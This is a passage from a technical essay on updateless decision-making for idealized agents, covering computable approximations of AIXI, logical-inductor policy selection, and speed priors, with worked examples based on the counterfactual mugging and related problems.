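The length of the table depends on the discounting. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, seven steps are enough to come within 0.01, and with two possible percepts at each step, the table has 127 entries. If each reward counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, the agent needs 44 steps and nearly 18 trillion entries.

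The proof shows that a good table exists but gives no way to find it, since it copies a policy that we would have to know already. Similarly, for any particular machine, either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts, but this doesn't help us decide which one does. Leike and Hutter similarly note that for any fixed lifetime, the best policy is a finite table and therefore trivially computable. The question becomes meaningful when we ask for one algorithm that produces the right table for every lifetime, and no such algorithm exists.

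An updateless agent can still search for a good table. Wyeth and Hutter show that the recursive value can be approximated from below when rewards are nonnegative, so the agent can compute rising lower bounds on each table's ex ante value. It can gradually add longer tables to the comparison and switch only when another table's bound exceeds that of its current table by more than $\varepsilon$. If values lie between 0 and 1, the agent switches fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ times (fewer than 20 for $\varepsilon = 0.05$), because each switch raises its bound by more than $\varepsilon$. No other table's value exceeds that of its final table by more than $\varepsilon$.

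The agent never learns whether it has made its last switch, which is a problem if it wants to commit to a table at the start. Suppose its two leading tables have lower bounds of 0.41 and 0.38, and programs with a total weight of 0.3 have not yet produced output. The second table could still be worth as much as 0.68. If every program were sure to keep producing output, the agent could wait until the undecided weight was smaller than its margin. This is why Leike and Hutter obtain a fully computable policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any single environment that never loses probability, if the discount weights are computable. In a universal mixture, some of the undecided weight belongs to programs that will never print anything more, and no algorithm can identify them all.

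No stopping rule can solve this in general. On the machine with the halting example, a wrong choice after the signal for a given program lowers ex ante value by at least an amount we can calculate in advance. If a table is guaranteed to be closer to the best than that amount, its choice after the signal shows whether the program halts. No algorithm can determine this for every program, so no algorithm can take any $\varepsilon$ and return a table guaranteed to be within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

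An agent that must act by a deadline can only commit to the table with the highest estimated value at the time, without a guarantee of how good it is. It could instead commit to a program that keeps improving its estimates while it acts. But that program is also a policy, and the agent has the same difficulty judging its ex ante value.

### Environments that respond to the policy

Leike and Hutter's theorems assume that percepts depend only on the actions taken, so they do not cover the counterfactual mugging or other cases where updating makes a difference. The proof about tables fails at the outset in these cases, because two policies that agree for $k$ steps can receive different rewards during those steps. Suppose Omega pays at the first step if the policy would hand over 100 dollars at step 1,000. An agent that follows a table for seven steps and refuses everything afterwards misses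 this payment, however heavily it discounts later rewards.

There may not even be a best policy. For example, a world could go through a list of all histories, calling the policy on each until it finds one where the policy prescribes a certain action. If this is the $n$-th history on the list, the policy gets a utility of 1 with probability $1 - 1/n$. A policy that first prescribes the action later in the list does better, but one that never prescribes it gets nothing because the search never ends.

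A weaker result seems to hold if worlds can consult the policy only by calling it on one history at a time. Each reward then arrives after finitely many calls. For any policy, finitely many of these rewards account for nearly all of its ex ante value, so a table covering the histories involved is worth at least nearly as much. The search by rising lower bounds still works because it doesn't rely on updating. This is only a sketch, and Leike and Hutter do not prove the result. The sketch also does not bound the table's length, which no longer depends on discounting alone.

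The sketch does not extend to worlds that respond to the agent's code in other ways, as the Snarks do, or to Kosoy's metric, where the link between the agent and the world is logical. Kosoy's estimates are ratios of sums over proofs, so finding a new proof can lower them, just as finding another program can lower a prediction from $M$. An agent that compared codes by these estimates could not rely on the limit of $1/\varepsilon$ switches.

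## What an agent commits to when it approximates the prior

An updateless agent can compare policies with the algorithm from the previous section. The algorithm keeps raising its lower bounds on the policies' ex ante values, but it never shows how close the leading policy is to the best one. The agent has to act in the meantime, so it must choose what to commit to. It could commit to the policy that looks best at some stage $k$, to whatever the algorithm recommends at each later moment, or to a procedure for deciding when to stop calculating.

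### A program that produces output late

These commitments can lead to different choices in the counterfactual mugging. In this constructed example, only three programs give the agent a payoff that depends on whether it pays or refuses. A 4-bit program runs the world where the coin lands tails, and it prints early because it only has to simulate someone asking for money. A 6-bit program runs the world where the coin lands heads, and it prints later because it first has to work out what the agent would do after tails. A 5-bit program runs the world of No-mega, who pays agents that would have refused, and it prints last. The agent starts each world with 100 dollars and cares about its final wealth, so no payoff is negative and the bounds can only rise.

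| Stage | Latest program to print | Bound for paying | Bound for refusing | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Tails world, weight 1/16 | 0 dollars | 6.25 dollars | Refuse |
| 1,000 | Heads world, weight 1/64 | 157.81 dollars | 7.81 dollars | Pay |
| 1,000,000 | No-mega's world, weight 1/32 | 160.94 dollars | 323.44 dollars | Refuse |

An agent that commits to its stage-10 policy refuses. The heads program's output then reverses the recommendation, although the weights in the prior have not changed. If nothing else prints after stage 1,000,000, refusing is the best policy, so the agent would have done better to commit at stage 10 than at stage 1,000, even though its estimates improved in between. *Solomonoff induction* points out the same weakness in predictions from the Solomonoff prior. These predictions are only limit computable, so a later approximation may be further from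 the truth than an earlier one.

Following the algorithm's latest recommendation avoids settling too early, but it can combine policies that don't work together. Suppose the agent acts twice. Choosing x both times is worth 0.5, choosing y both times is worth 0.6, and choosing one of each is worth nothing. If the algorithm recommends the all-x policy before the first action and the all-y policy before the second, the agent gets nothing. It can avoid this by comparing only policies that agree with what it has already done. But if a predictor has responded to what the agent would do later, the reward depends on the combined policy, including when the agent switches, and none of the recommendations came from an estimate of that policy's value.

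A stopping procedure seems more promising because the agent could evaluate it in advance, but any computable one can miss output that would have changed the decision. A program can run the procedure, wait until it stops, and only then print that output. This program need not be much longer than a description of the procedure. A 250-bit program has weight at most $2^{-250}$, which hardly matters when utility is bounded. The main difficulty is still the unknown combined weight of all the programs that print such output after the agent stops.

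*Solomonoff induction* argues that a predictor with a computable stopping rule is no longer universal, and that nobody can follow an uncomputable rule. Universality is lost because of the same argument that showed $M$ to be uncomputable, which works against any computable predictor by using a program that always prints the bit with the lower predicted probability. Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963. A halting oracle would not help, because the argument also applies to predictors that consult the oracle.

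### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff's prior often object that it depends on the reference machine and is uncomputable. Defenders usually reply that priors from different machines converge as data come in, and that the prior has computable approximations. Neth (2023), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies are in tension because the computable approximations do not always converge.

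*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that when a computable process generates the data, an exact Solomonoff predictor's beliefs about any future event approach the true probabilities, even with a terrible reference machine. The beliefs of two such predictors therefore also approach each other. This convergence requires the prior to give every computable process some fixed share of its weight. Putnam's argument shows that no computable approximation can meet this condition.

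Two approximations that use the same reference machine can disagree forever, however much data they see. Suppose one predictor allows programs only a short running time and another allows much more. As in Putnam's diagonal argument, a program can run the faster predictor and always output the opposite of the bit that predictor favors. This program takes too long to run for the faster predictor to include it. If the slower predictor does include it, then on the resulting sequence the slower predictor's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1, while the faster predictor's never exceeds 1/2.

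An agent acts on its approximation of the prior, so two agents may disagree in the long run even if their exact priors would agree. Describing the approximation as the agent's current guess at what its beliefs imply, rather than as a belief itself, doesn't rule out this disagreement. A better defence is that the sequences that produce it are contrived, and that reasonable approximations should agree on ordinary data.

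This defence relies on data to remove the disagreement, so it is weaker for an updateless agent. Suppose one agent stops at stage 10 in the example above, a second stops at stage 1,000, and Omega asks both for money after tails. If they are updateless, the first refuses and the second pays. No later observation can make them agree, because neither reweights the heads world when it sees tails. If they updated, both would drop the heads world after seeing tails and refuse, so the difference between their approximations would not matter.

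An updateless agent that nothing predicts can learn from data as an updating agent does, and Neth's dilemma affects both in the same way. If something does predict the agent, convergence with data is a weak defence even of the exact prior, so the agent depends entirely on having a good machine and a good approximation. Two updateless agents with the same machine may still come to agree by calculating for longer, but only if they have not already committed to their early policies.

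### AIXItl

The simplest way to approximate AIXI is to leave out every environment whose program is too long or too slow. Hutter finds that such an agent is guaranteed to outperform only agents that plan by brute force. This guarantee is weak in chess, where a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays badly.

Hutter (2001), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on Algorithmic Probability*, proposes AIXItl, which limits the length and running time of policies instead. Each candidate is a program that outputs an action at every step, together with a claim about how much reward it can expect from then on. AIXItl trusts a program only if it has a proof that the program never claims more than its true expected reward under the universal mixture. It works as follows:

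1. Before acting, it goes through all strings of a fixed length $l_P$ and keeps each program for which one of these strings is such a proof.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each step, it runs the remaining programs for up to $t$ units of time. If a program has not answered by then, AIXItl treats its claim as zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

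The highest claim is always at least as high as the claim of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. Choosing each action takes on the order of $t \times 2^l$ operations, or about $10^{15}$ when $l = 30$ and $t$ is a million. Checking the proofs at the start takes on the order of $l_P^2 \times 2^{l_P}$ operations. That is about $10^{34}$ if $l_P$ is only 100, and Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$.

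Proofs can partly solve the problem of late output. Hutter notes that an agent can prove a value is high without running the slow programs that contribute most of it. In the mugging, an updateless agent that used this method might prove at stage 10 that the heads program will eventually pay 10,000 dollars. But a proof search can also miss a program that acts well without being able to justify a high claim, or one that never overrates itself even though every proof of this is too long. Wyeth and Hutter note that how well AIXItl converges to AIXI depends on the strength of its proof system.

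AIXItl chooses among its programs again at every step, and Hutter's argument relies on this. The claims that programs can justify approach the true values at rates that vary over time, which he considers harmless because AIXItl can switch programs. An agent that chose one program at the start would lose this protection. Suppose program A can justify a claim of 0.6 at the start, while program B can justify only 0.5 although it is worth 0.9. After a few percepts, B may be able to justify 0.8. AIXItl would then switch to B, while an agent committed to A could not. Choosing ex ante and choosing by updating can therefore lead to different behaviour when an agent has limited computing power, even if nothing predicts the agent's behaviour.

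Switching programs also has a drawback, because the new program may have to continue a strategy that another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's game of chess, and expects fewer problems when tasks divide into loosely connected episodes.

### The context-tree version

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, replace the universal mixture with one that a computer can calculate exactly. Each model in their mixture is a tree that looks at the most recent bits of the history, up to a maximum depth $D$, to decide which of its leaves applies. The leaf then predicts the next bit from the bits that followed the same context before. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it gives another one the probability

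$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

A tree's prior weight is $2^{-c}$, where $c$ is the number of bits in a simple code for its shape, so small trees have more weight. With $D = 2$ there are five trees: the one that ignores the recent bits has weight 1/2, and each of the other four has weight 1/8. With $D = 5$ there are 458,330 trees, but a recursion adds up all their predictions in time proportional to $D$ for each new bit.

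No tree can produce its first output late, so no weight remains undetermined. But a mixture of only these trees leaves out most worlds. If a lever pulled at the start determines a reward more than $D$ bits later, no tree can represent the connection, so the agent can't learn it from any amount of evidence. Veness and colleagues guarantee good predictions only in environments where the next percept always depends in the same way on a fixed number of recent steps. To argue that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, they also assume the agent can recover from any mistake.

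Veness and colleagues' agent plans by sampling possible futures, since the time needed to examine every future grows exponentially with the number of steps. They sometimes force it to explore, and they tested it on nine problems, from a four-cell maze to a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its surroundings. The agent always plans the same number of steps ahead, as many as their computing resources allow. Lattimore and Hutter showed that such a horizon makes an agent's preferences change over time, so this agent can abandon its earlier plans even when nothing predicts it.

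| | AIXItl | Context-tree version |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds in the prior | The whole universal mixture | Worlds that trees of depth at most $D$ can describe |
| Choices made in advance | Program length, time per step, proof length, axioms and rules of inference | Tree depth, encoding of percepts as bits, search horizon, exploration rule |
| What can change during the agent's life | The program that chooses the action | The weights of the trees and the predictions at their leaves |

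Both agents update on their observations. An updateless agent that borrowed either method would also have to make the choices in the middle row before observing anything, and these can matter as much as the choice of reference machine. For example, such an agent using context trees would give no weight to a predictor that reads its policy.

### Choosing with early mathematical beliefs

What a program prints is a mathematical fact, so an agent that revises its policy as programs print is learning mathematics. Dai's version of updateless choice does not allow for this, which is why Wyeth worries about mathematical errors. In the example, the agent that commits at stage 10 still acts at stage 1,000 as if the heads program will never print anything, and it keeps refusing even after it has seen the program print.

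Always using the agent's latest mathematical beliefs is not a good solution either. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, with odd meaning heads and even meaning tails. Before calculating the digit, the agent considers both results equally likely and prefers the policy of paying. If it then calculates that the digit is even and re-evaluates its policy, it refuses. To keep paying, the agent has to choose its policy from a standpoint where it does not know the digit.

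An exact universal prior does not provide this standpoint, as *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains. A short program prints all the digits of pi. A string that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a longer program, because the program must also specify where the change occurs. For a typical digit around the millionth, this takes about 20 extra bits, so the altered string gets about a millionth of the weight of pi. In the earlier example, paying stopped being the better policy once the gap exceeded about 6.6 bits, so an agent with these weights refuses to pay if the digit is even. The post concludes that a universal prior can represent uncertainty about which world one is in, but not about the result of a calculation. An agent that pays in this case does so because its approximation has not yet computed the digit.

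A logical inductor can represent this uncertainty. It is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them in stages. The probabilities work like prices in a market where programs bet on the statements, and over time no sufficiently fast program can keep exploiting them. Writing $P_n$ for the inductor's beliefs at stage $n$, Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes to choose a policy at a much earlier stage $f(n)$ and let that policy decide how to use $P_n$:

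$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}[\,U \mid \text{the agent follows } \pi\,], \qquad \text{action} = \pi_n(P_n).$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility. On rare occasions the agent also picks a policy at random, so that the inductor learns what other policies lead to.

This partly answers Wyeth's objection. The agent commits to a policy chosen using its early beliefs, but that policy can be to rely on later mathematics for most purposes and still pay Omega when the digit turns out to be even. The agent can then correct ordinary mathematical errors without losing the benefit of its earlier standpoint.

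The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can calculate what the predictor has put in the box, which tempts it to take both boxes. If the agent selects its policy early enough, the predictor can reproduce the selection and respond to the resulting policy, so taking one box is the better policy.

Whether the agent pays Omega depends on $f(n)$, the stage at which it chooses its policy. Suppose $n$ is a million and the inductor works out Omega's digit at stage 500. If $f(n) = \log_2 n$, the agent chooses at about stage 20 and pays. If $f(n) = \sqrt{n}$, it chooses at stage 1,000, already knows the digit, and refuses. But choosing early means relying on poor beliefs. If the inductor needs 100 stages to form sensible ones, $\sqrt{n}$ is large enough once $n$ is 10,000, but $\log_2 n$ isn't until $n$ is about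 $10^{30}$. Demski accepts this trade-off, since paying Omega for digits that are easier to calculate means taking crazier possibilities seriously. The method gives no guidance on which $f$ to use.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could begin by looking for problems like the mugging and immediately decide how to respond. Demski replied that a logical inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognise these problems or to decide what to do about them.

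Rising lower bounds are an even worse basis for such a choice. At stage 10 in the first example, refusing has a bound of 6.25 dollars. The policy of following the recommendation from stage 1,000,000 has a bound of zero, because the algorithm has not yet computed that recommendation. An agent that chose by these bounds would not wait for better estimates. To see the value of waiting, it needs expectations about what unfinished programs will print, which have to come from something like a logical inductor.

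Policy selection probably also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing safely is worth 10, but a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, which makes crossing worth 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only when exploring, and crossing would then lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a statement is true if provable can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0 and concludes that it should not cross, even if it began with good beliefs. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only delays this, because any $f$ that keeps growing eventually reaches a stage at which the inductor finds the proof. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and Christiano doubted it.

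The agent also cannot reconsider the policy it has selected. The policy may be sophisticated enough to search for better policies and imitate them, but nothing guarantees this. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without undermining its earlier choices, but doubts that this method can provide one.

Richard Ngo later suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto replied that adding stages gives more protection against learning too much, but also leads to more silly decisions at the earliest stage. Soto thinks there is no general solution, because an agent can know which information to ignore only if it has already thought about that information or happened to start with the right prior.

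## Priors that penalise running time

The universal prior gives two programs of equal length the same weight, even if one prints after ten steps and the other takes billions of years. An agent that runs each program for a limited time gives no weight to those that print too late. A speed prior instead lowers the weight of slow programs gradually, so late output matters less and an algorithm can work out when it is safe to stop. But it also lowers the weight of many programs whose worlds contain predictors, simulated civilisations or a great deal of physics, because those programs are slow.

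### Length and time in one measure

Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds running time to program length. If $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$ on the reference machine, then

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) + \log_2 t(p,x)\}.$$

Doubling the running time therefore raises Kt by one bit, as much as adding one bit to the program. Suppose program A has 100 bits and runs for $2^{20}$ steps, about a million, while program B has 90 bits and runs for $2^{60}$ steps. If both print the same string, a prior based on length alone gives B $2^{10}$ times the weight of A. With Kt, the totals are 120 bits for A and 150 bits for B, so A gets $2^{30}$ times the weight of B.

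Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn Kt into a prior by dividing each program's weight by its running time:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p\text{ prints }x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, had already proposed a different prior, $S_{Fast}$. It comes from an algorithm called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of up to $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. In phase 5, for example, each of the two 1-bit programs gets 16 steps, each of the four 2-bit programs gets 8, and so on down to the 5-bit programs, which get one step each. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so the prior gives it half the weight:

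$$S_{Fast}(x) = \sum_i 2^{-i} \sum_{p\text{ prints }x\text{ in phase }i} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

A program first prints $x$ in the phase whose number is its length plus the logarithm of its running time, rounded up. Program A does so in phase 120, where it contributes $2^{-120} \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-220}$, and all the later phases together only double this. Filan and colleagues show that, up to a constant factor,

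$$S_{Fast}(x) \approx \sum_{p\text{ prints }x} \frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

Length counts twice here, because a longer program gets fewer steps in each phase and also has a lower weight within the phase.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-90}$ | B by $2^{10}$ |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-120}$ | $2^{-150}$ | A by $2^{30}$ |
| $S_{Fast}$ | $2^{-220}$ | $2^{-240}$ | A by $2^{20}$ |

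Under $S_{Kt}$, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a total weight of at most $1/t$. Worlds that need more than a million steps therefore have at most a millionth of the weight together. Schmidhuber took a rule of this kind as the starting point for $S_{Fast}$.

The rule also makes an agent discount later rewards, even if its utility function doesn't. A program that takes ten steps per percept has half as much weight after 2,000 percepts as after 1,000. Both priors are semimeasures, so the proof that updating makes no difference when nothing predicts the agent still applies.

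### Predictions and their cost

The prior $S_{Kt}$ predicts well if some algorithm can estimate the true probability of any string, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time. Let $L_n$ be the expected loss over $n$ predictions of someone who knows the true distribution. Filan and colleagues prove that a predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ then has an expected loss of at most

$$L_n + 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n).$$

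For the Solomonoff prior, the same formula holds with $D_n$ below a constant. If the sequence is deterministic and correct predictions incur no loss, $L_n$ is zero, and the number of mistakes under the running-time penalty grows at most logarithmically. For example, suppose a 100-bit program needs $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits. After a million bits, its weight is about $2^{-140}$, so the predictor's total logarithmic loss is at most about 140 bits, compared with at most 100 bits under the Solomonoff prior.

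Filan and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic bound for $S_{Fast}$ when a program can print the sequence in polynomial time. They leave open whether $S_{Fast}$ predicts random sequences well, but suspect that it doesn't. A program that prints $n$ coin tosses has to contain them, and because length counts twice, each possible sequence of tosses has a weight of at most about $2^{-2n}$. All $2^n$ sequences together have a weight of about $2^{-n}$. Even without the penalty for running time, an agent with this prior would value a reward that comes after ten real coin tosses at roughly a thousandth of one that comes before them.

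The advantage of $S_{Fast}$ is that it is cheaper to compute.

| | $S_{Fast}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Approximating the prior of any string | Exponential time | Doubly exponential time |
| Approximating it along a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| Approximating it in polynomial time for every string | Impossible | Impossible |

The difference comes from how much weight can still be missing after $k$ phases. This is at most $2^{-k}$ for $S_{Fast}$, but the bound for $S_{Kt}$ is a looser $2/(k+1)$, because so many long programs finish quickly. Suppose the prior of a string is $2^{-20}$ and we want to compute it to within 1 per cent. The method of Filan and colleagues needs 27 phases for $S_{Fast}$, or about 7 billion steps. For $S_{Kt}$ it needs about 210 million phases, and each phase roughly doubles the number of steps.

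Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for all strings. The argument is the same as for the uncomputability of $M$, with a fast program in place of an arbitrary one. An older method by Vovk fixes a polynomial time limit in advance, which $S_{Kt}$ does not require. Vovk's predictor therefore runs in polynomial time, but it has no guarantee for data from slower processes.

The bounds on missing weight let an updateless agent work out when unfinished programs no longer matter, which it could never do under a universal prior. In the previous section's example, the tails program printed at stage 10, the heads program at stage 1,000 and No-mega's program at stage 1,000,000. If we treat these stages as running times and use $S_{Kt}$, the tails world contributes 0.625 dollars in favour of refusing and the heads world contributes 0.156 dollars in favour of paying. After running every program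 for 25,000 steps, the agent knows that the remaining computations have a total weight of at most 0.00004. If no world changes the comparison by more than 10,000 dollars, they can contribute at most 0.40 dollars, too little to reverse the lead of 0.469 dollars. The agent can therefore commit to refusing without waiting for No-mega's world. The calculation is finite but hopeless in practice, since it includes programs of up to 25,000 bits.

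Finding the best policy takes even more computation. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, replace AIXI's universal prior with a shortened version of $S_{Fast}$ that considers only programs as long as the string. Evaluating it for a string of $n$ bits takes on the order of $n^4 2^n$ computational steps. Planning multiplies this by the number of possible sequences of actions and percepts, which is $2^7 \times 2^7 = 16{,}384$ when planning seven steps with two actions and two percepts. A quantum computer could reduce the factor $2^n$ to $2^{n/2}$, but Catt and Hutter suspect that no quantum algorithm computes this prior exponentially faster.

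If worlds can read the agent's policy, even this search is not enough, because the agent has to compare whole tables of actions, and there are $2^{127}$ such tables for the same seven steps.

An updateless agent can, however, avoid one hard computation. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) constructs a single process that can be sampled efficiently and that, in a certain sense, covers every process samplable within a given polynomial time. But drawing a sample that agrees with a given past is hard if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). An updating agent needs samples that agree with its observations, while an updateless agent scores policies under the prior and can sample from it directly.

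If values lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound on sampling error shows that about 19,000 independently sampled worlds are enough to estimate the values of all $2^{127}$ tables to within 0.05, with 99 per cent confidence. This also works for worlds that read the policy, if each sampled world can be run with each table. Finding the best table still requires a huge search, and the sample contains little information about what to do after rare observations.

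A prior can also be computable but too slow to use in practice. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys what is known about finding programs that are both short and fast. We can always determine whether some program of at most $s$ bits prints a given string within $t$ steps by trying every such program. Whether a much quicker method exists depends on unsolved questions about the limits of computation, including whether secure cryptography is possible.

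### The mugging when time counts

A predictor that works out what the agent would do makes its world slower to compute. Consider the counterfactual mugging with separate programs of equal length for heads and tails, and let $t_H$ and $t_T$ be the numbers of steps they need to reach the payment. Under $S_{Kt}$, paying is the better policy if

$$\frac{10{,}000}{t_H} > \frac{100}{t_T}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad t_H < 100\,t_T.$$

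The table again rescales the two weights to add up to one.

| Running time of heads relative to tails | Value of paying | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950 dollars | Pay |
| 10 | 818 dollars | Pay |
| 50 | 98 dollars | Pay |
| 100 | 0 dollars | Indifferent |
| 1,000 | −90 dollars | Refuse |

A 128-fold slowdown thus has the same effect as the seven extra bits that made an agent refuse under a length-only prior. $S_{Fast}$ gives the same result if the programs are equally long. But $S_{Fast}$ counts length twice, so if running times are equal, the heads program can be only about 3.3 bits longer before refusing becomes the better policy, compared with 6.6 bits under $S_{Kt}$.

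A time penalty matters even if a single program tosses the coin. Heads and tails have equal weight at the moment of the toss, but the heads branch loses weight while Omega calculates. The agent can regard the coin as fair and still refuse to pay, because it gives less weight to a reward that takes longer to compute.

This effect depends on what else the program has to compute. Suppose a toy world reaches the payment on tails after a million steps, and Omega's prediction adds a billion steps on heads. The program for heads then runs about 1,000 times as long, so the agent refuses to pay. But if both worlds first spend a trillion steps on the history of a planet, the prediction adds only 0.1 per cent to the running time, and paying is worth nearly 4,950 dollars again. The penalty therefore reduces the weight of worlds with predictors much more when those worlds are small and bare than when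 they are large and detailed.

If a world program has to run the agent's policy, the policy's own running time may count as well. Long deliberation makes an agent slower to simulate, which lowers the weight of worlds where a predictor simulates it. A quick policy such as "pay when asked" avoids this. The agent can also make a loss count for less by delaying it. If it hands over the 100 dollars only after the tails program has run 100 times as long as it otherwise would, the loss counts as if it were one dollar. A designer could prevent this by leaving calls to the policy out of the running time, but then predictors that simply call it would incur almost no penalty.

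A world can also contain all the information that determines the agent's choice but be unable to compute the choice from it in time. Goldberg and colleagues note that Kolmogorov complexity has symmetry of information, which means that one string contains about as much information about a second as the second contains about the first. This property can fail once programs have to be fast. Multiplying two large primes is quick, for example, but no one knows a fast classical method for recovering them from their product. So even a strong dependence between an agent and its world, of the kind that Meulemans and colleagues measured, does not guarantee that the world can predict the agent quickly.

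### Simulators and dogmatic worlds

How well a time penalty defends against the civilisations in the malign prior argument depends on how much slower the program that simulates them is than the direct program for the same data. The civilisations need a long time to evolve, but the direct program for a camera's data may also have to simulate billions of years of physics before the camera exists.

The simulators have to run our world inside theirs. Christiano's and Xu's rough estimates give the simulators' program an advantage of 0 to 20 bits over the direct one. Under $S_{Kt}$, a slowdown of $2^{20}$, or about a million, would cancel even a 20-bit advantage. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, where Schmidhuber first set out the speed prior, points out that if a universe takes a fixed amount of computing per time step, its inhabitants can simulate universes like it with only a constant slowdown.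 But that constant could easily exceed a million.

Programs that skip the physics may get more weight than both. Suppose the direct program is 300 bits long and takes $2^{200}$ steps, while a statistical model of the camera's data is 400 bits long and takes $2^{40}$. If both predict the data equally well, their Kt values are 500 bits for the direct program and 440 for the statistical model, so the statistical model gets $2^{60}$ times the weight. This is harmless for a predictor but a problem for an agent that cares about people, because nearly all the weight goes to a world that produces camera images without containing any people.

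The penalty gives an updateless agent less protection from simulators who bargain over its policy, because they only need to find out what the policy prescribes and don't have to simulate the agent's world. In the earlier example, the agent accepted their offer if their universe had a description nine bits shorter than its own. Under $S_{Kt}$, it accepts the same offer if the two descriptions are equally long but their universe takes less than 1/500 as long to compute.

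The penalty also favours dogmatic worlds. A world that gives zero reward forever after any departure from a policy of doing nothing only has to check for an action and then output zeros. If an ordinary world takes 1,000 steps per percept and the dogmatic world takes one, then after an early departure the penalty increases the dogmatic world's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000, or ten bits, on top of any advantage from having a shorter program.

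### Large and quantum worlds

A prior based on length alone does not penalise a universe for its size, because the same short laws can govern one planet or a trillion galaxies. Suppose that simulating only our neighbourhood, with moving points of light in place of distant stars, takes 50 extra bits of program but cuts the running time by a factor of $10^{20}$, which reduces the time term of Kt by about 66 bits. A prior based on length alone then gives the full universe $2^{50}$ times the weight of the reduced one, while a prior based on Kt gives the reduced one about $2^{16}$ times the weight of the full one. An updateless agent with the Kt prior would care very little about how its policy affects anyone in the distant parts of the universe.

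Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003) gives an example that counts against penalising running time. Everyone believes that apples on planets in other galaxies fall, although nobody can check, because a theory with separate laws for those apples would be more complicated. But a strong enough time penalty favours theories that leave those apples out altogether.

Quantum physics increases the penalty further. With the best general methods known, an ordinary computer needs about $2^n$ steps to simulate $n$ fully entangled quantum bits, so the prior weight of a world that contains a working device with 300 of them could fall by a factor of about $2^{300}$. Schmidhuber accepted this consequence and predicted in 2003 that large-scale quantum computing would not work well. An updating agent that saw such a device work would reject every program that predicted failure. An updateless agent would use the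 observation to choose its action in that situation, but if worlds without such devices also respond to its policy, they would keep their much greater weight in its choice of policy.

### Evidence or convenience

Whether these consequences are acceptable depends on the reason for the penalty. Schmidhuber argues that running time is evidence about the world. Suppose a "Great Programmer" computes all possible universes, has limited resources, and uses the most efficient method, which is FAST. Its early phases are then more likely to take place than its late ones, so observers should expect to live in a universe that is quick to compute. Schmidhuber draws several further predictions from this:

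- The probability that our universe lasts $2^n$ times longer than it has so far is at most about $2^{-n}$.
- Apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, follow a fast pseudorandom rule that nobody has found yet.
- When quantum theory allows several outcomes, observers are more likely to see one that a short and fast program computes.

These predictions require much more than Solomonoff's assumption that the probabilities of the data are computable. They also depend on Schmidhuber's assumptions that a machine computes the universe deterministically and that computing time is scarce for whoever runs it. Finding the rule behind neutron decay would be strong evidence for this view. Schmidhuber acknowledges that failing to find it would prove little, because no one can say in advance how long the search should take.

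A weaker argument uses the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can efficiently simulate any realistic process. Voitovych and colleagues treat the thesis as a claim about nature and show how it would help a learner. The learner sees a series of data points and predicts a yes-or-no label for each. Their algorithm learns any sufficiently simple class of labelling rules from data generated by any process that can be sampled within a given polynomial time. The algorithm's error rate depends on the time-bounded complexity of the process.

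This is a good reason to doubt worlds that need exponential time, but not to halve a world's weight whenever its running time doubles, since a universe twice as large can be just as efficient for its size. Catt and Hutter note that quantum computers may refute the thesis. Voitovych and colleagues also assume that the labelling rule does not change in response to the learner's predictions, which rules out the predictors that make updateless choice different.

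Catt and Hutter use the speed prior because it is easier to compute than Solomonoff's. A limit on computing time can also describe the observer instead of the world. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers an observer that can only run models within a time limit $T$. The observer picks the model that minimises the combined length of the model and the data encoded with it. The model's length is the data's "epiplexity", which measures the structure the observer can detect. The length of the encoded data measures what looks random to the observer. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to an observer with a low limit, although a short program produces it. A higher limit can reveal the structure in the same data.

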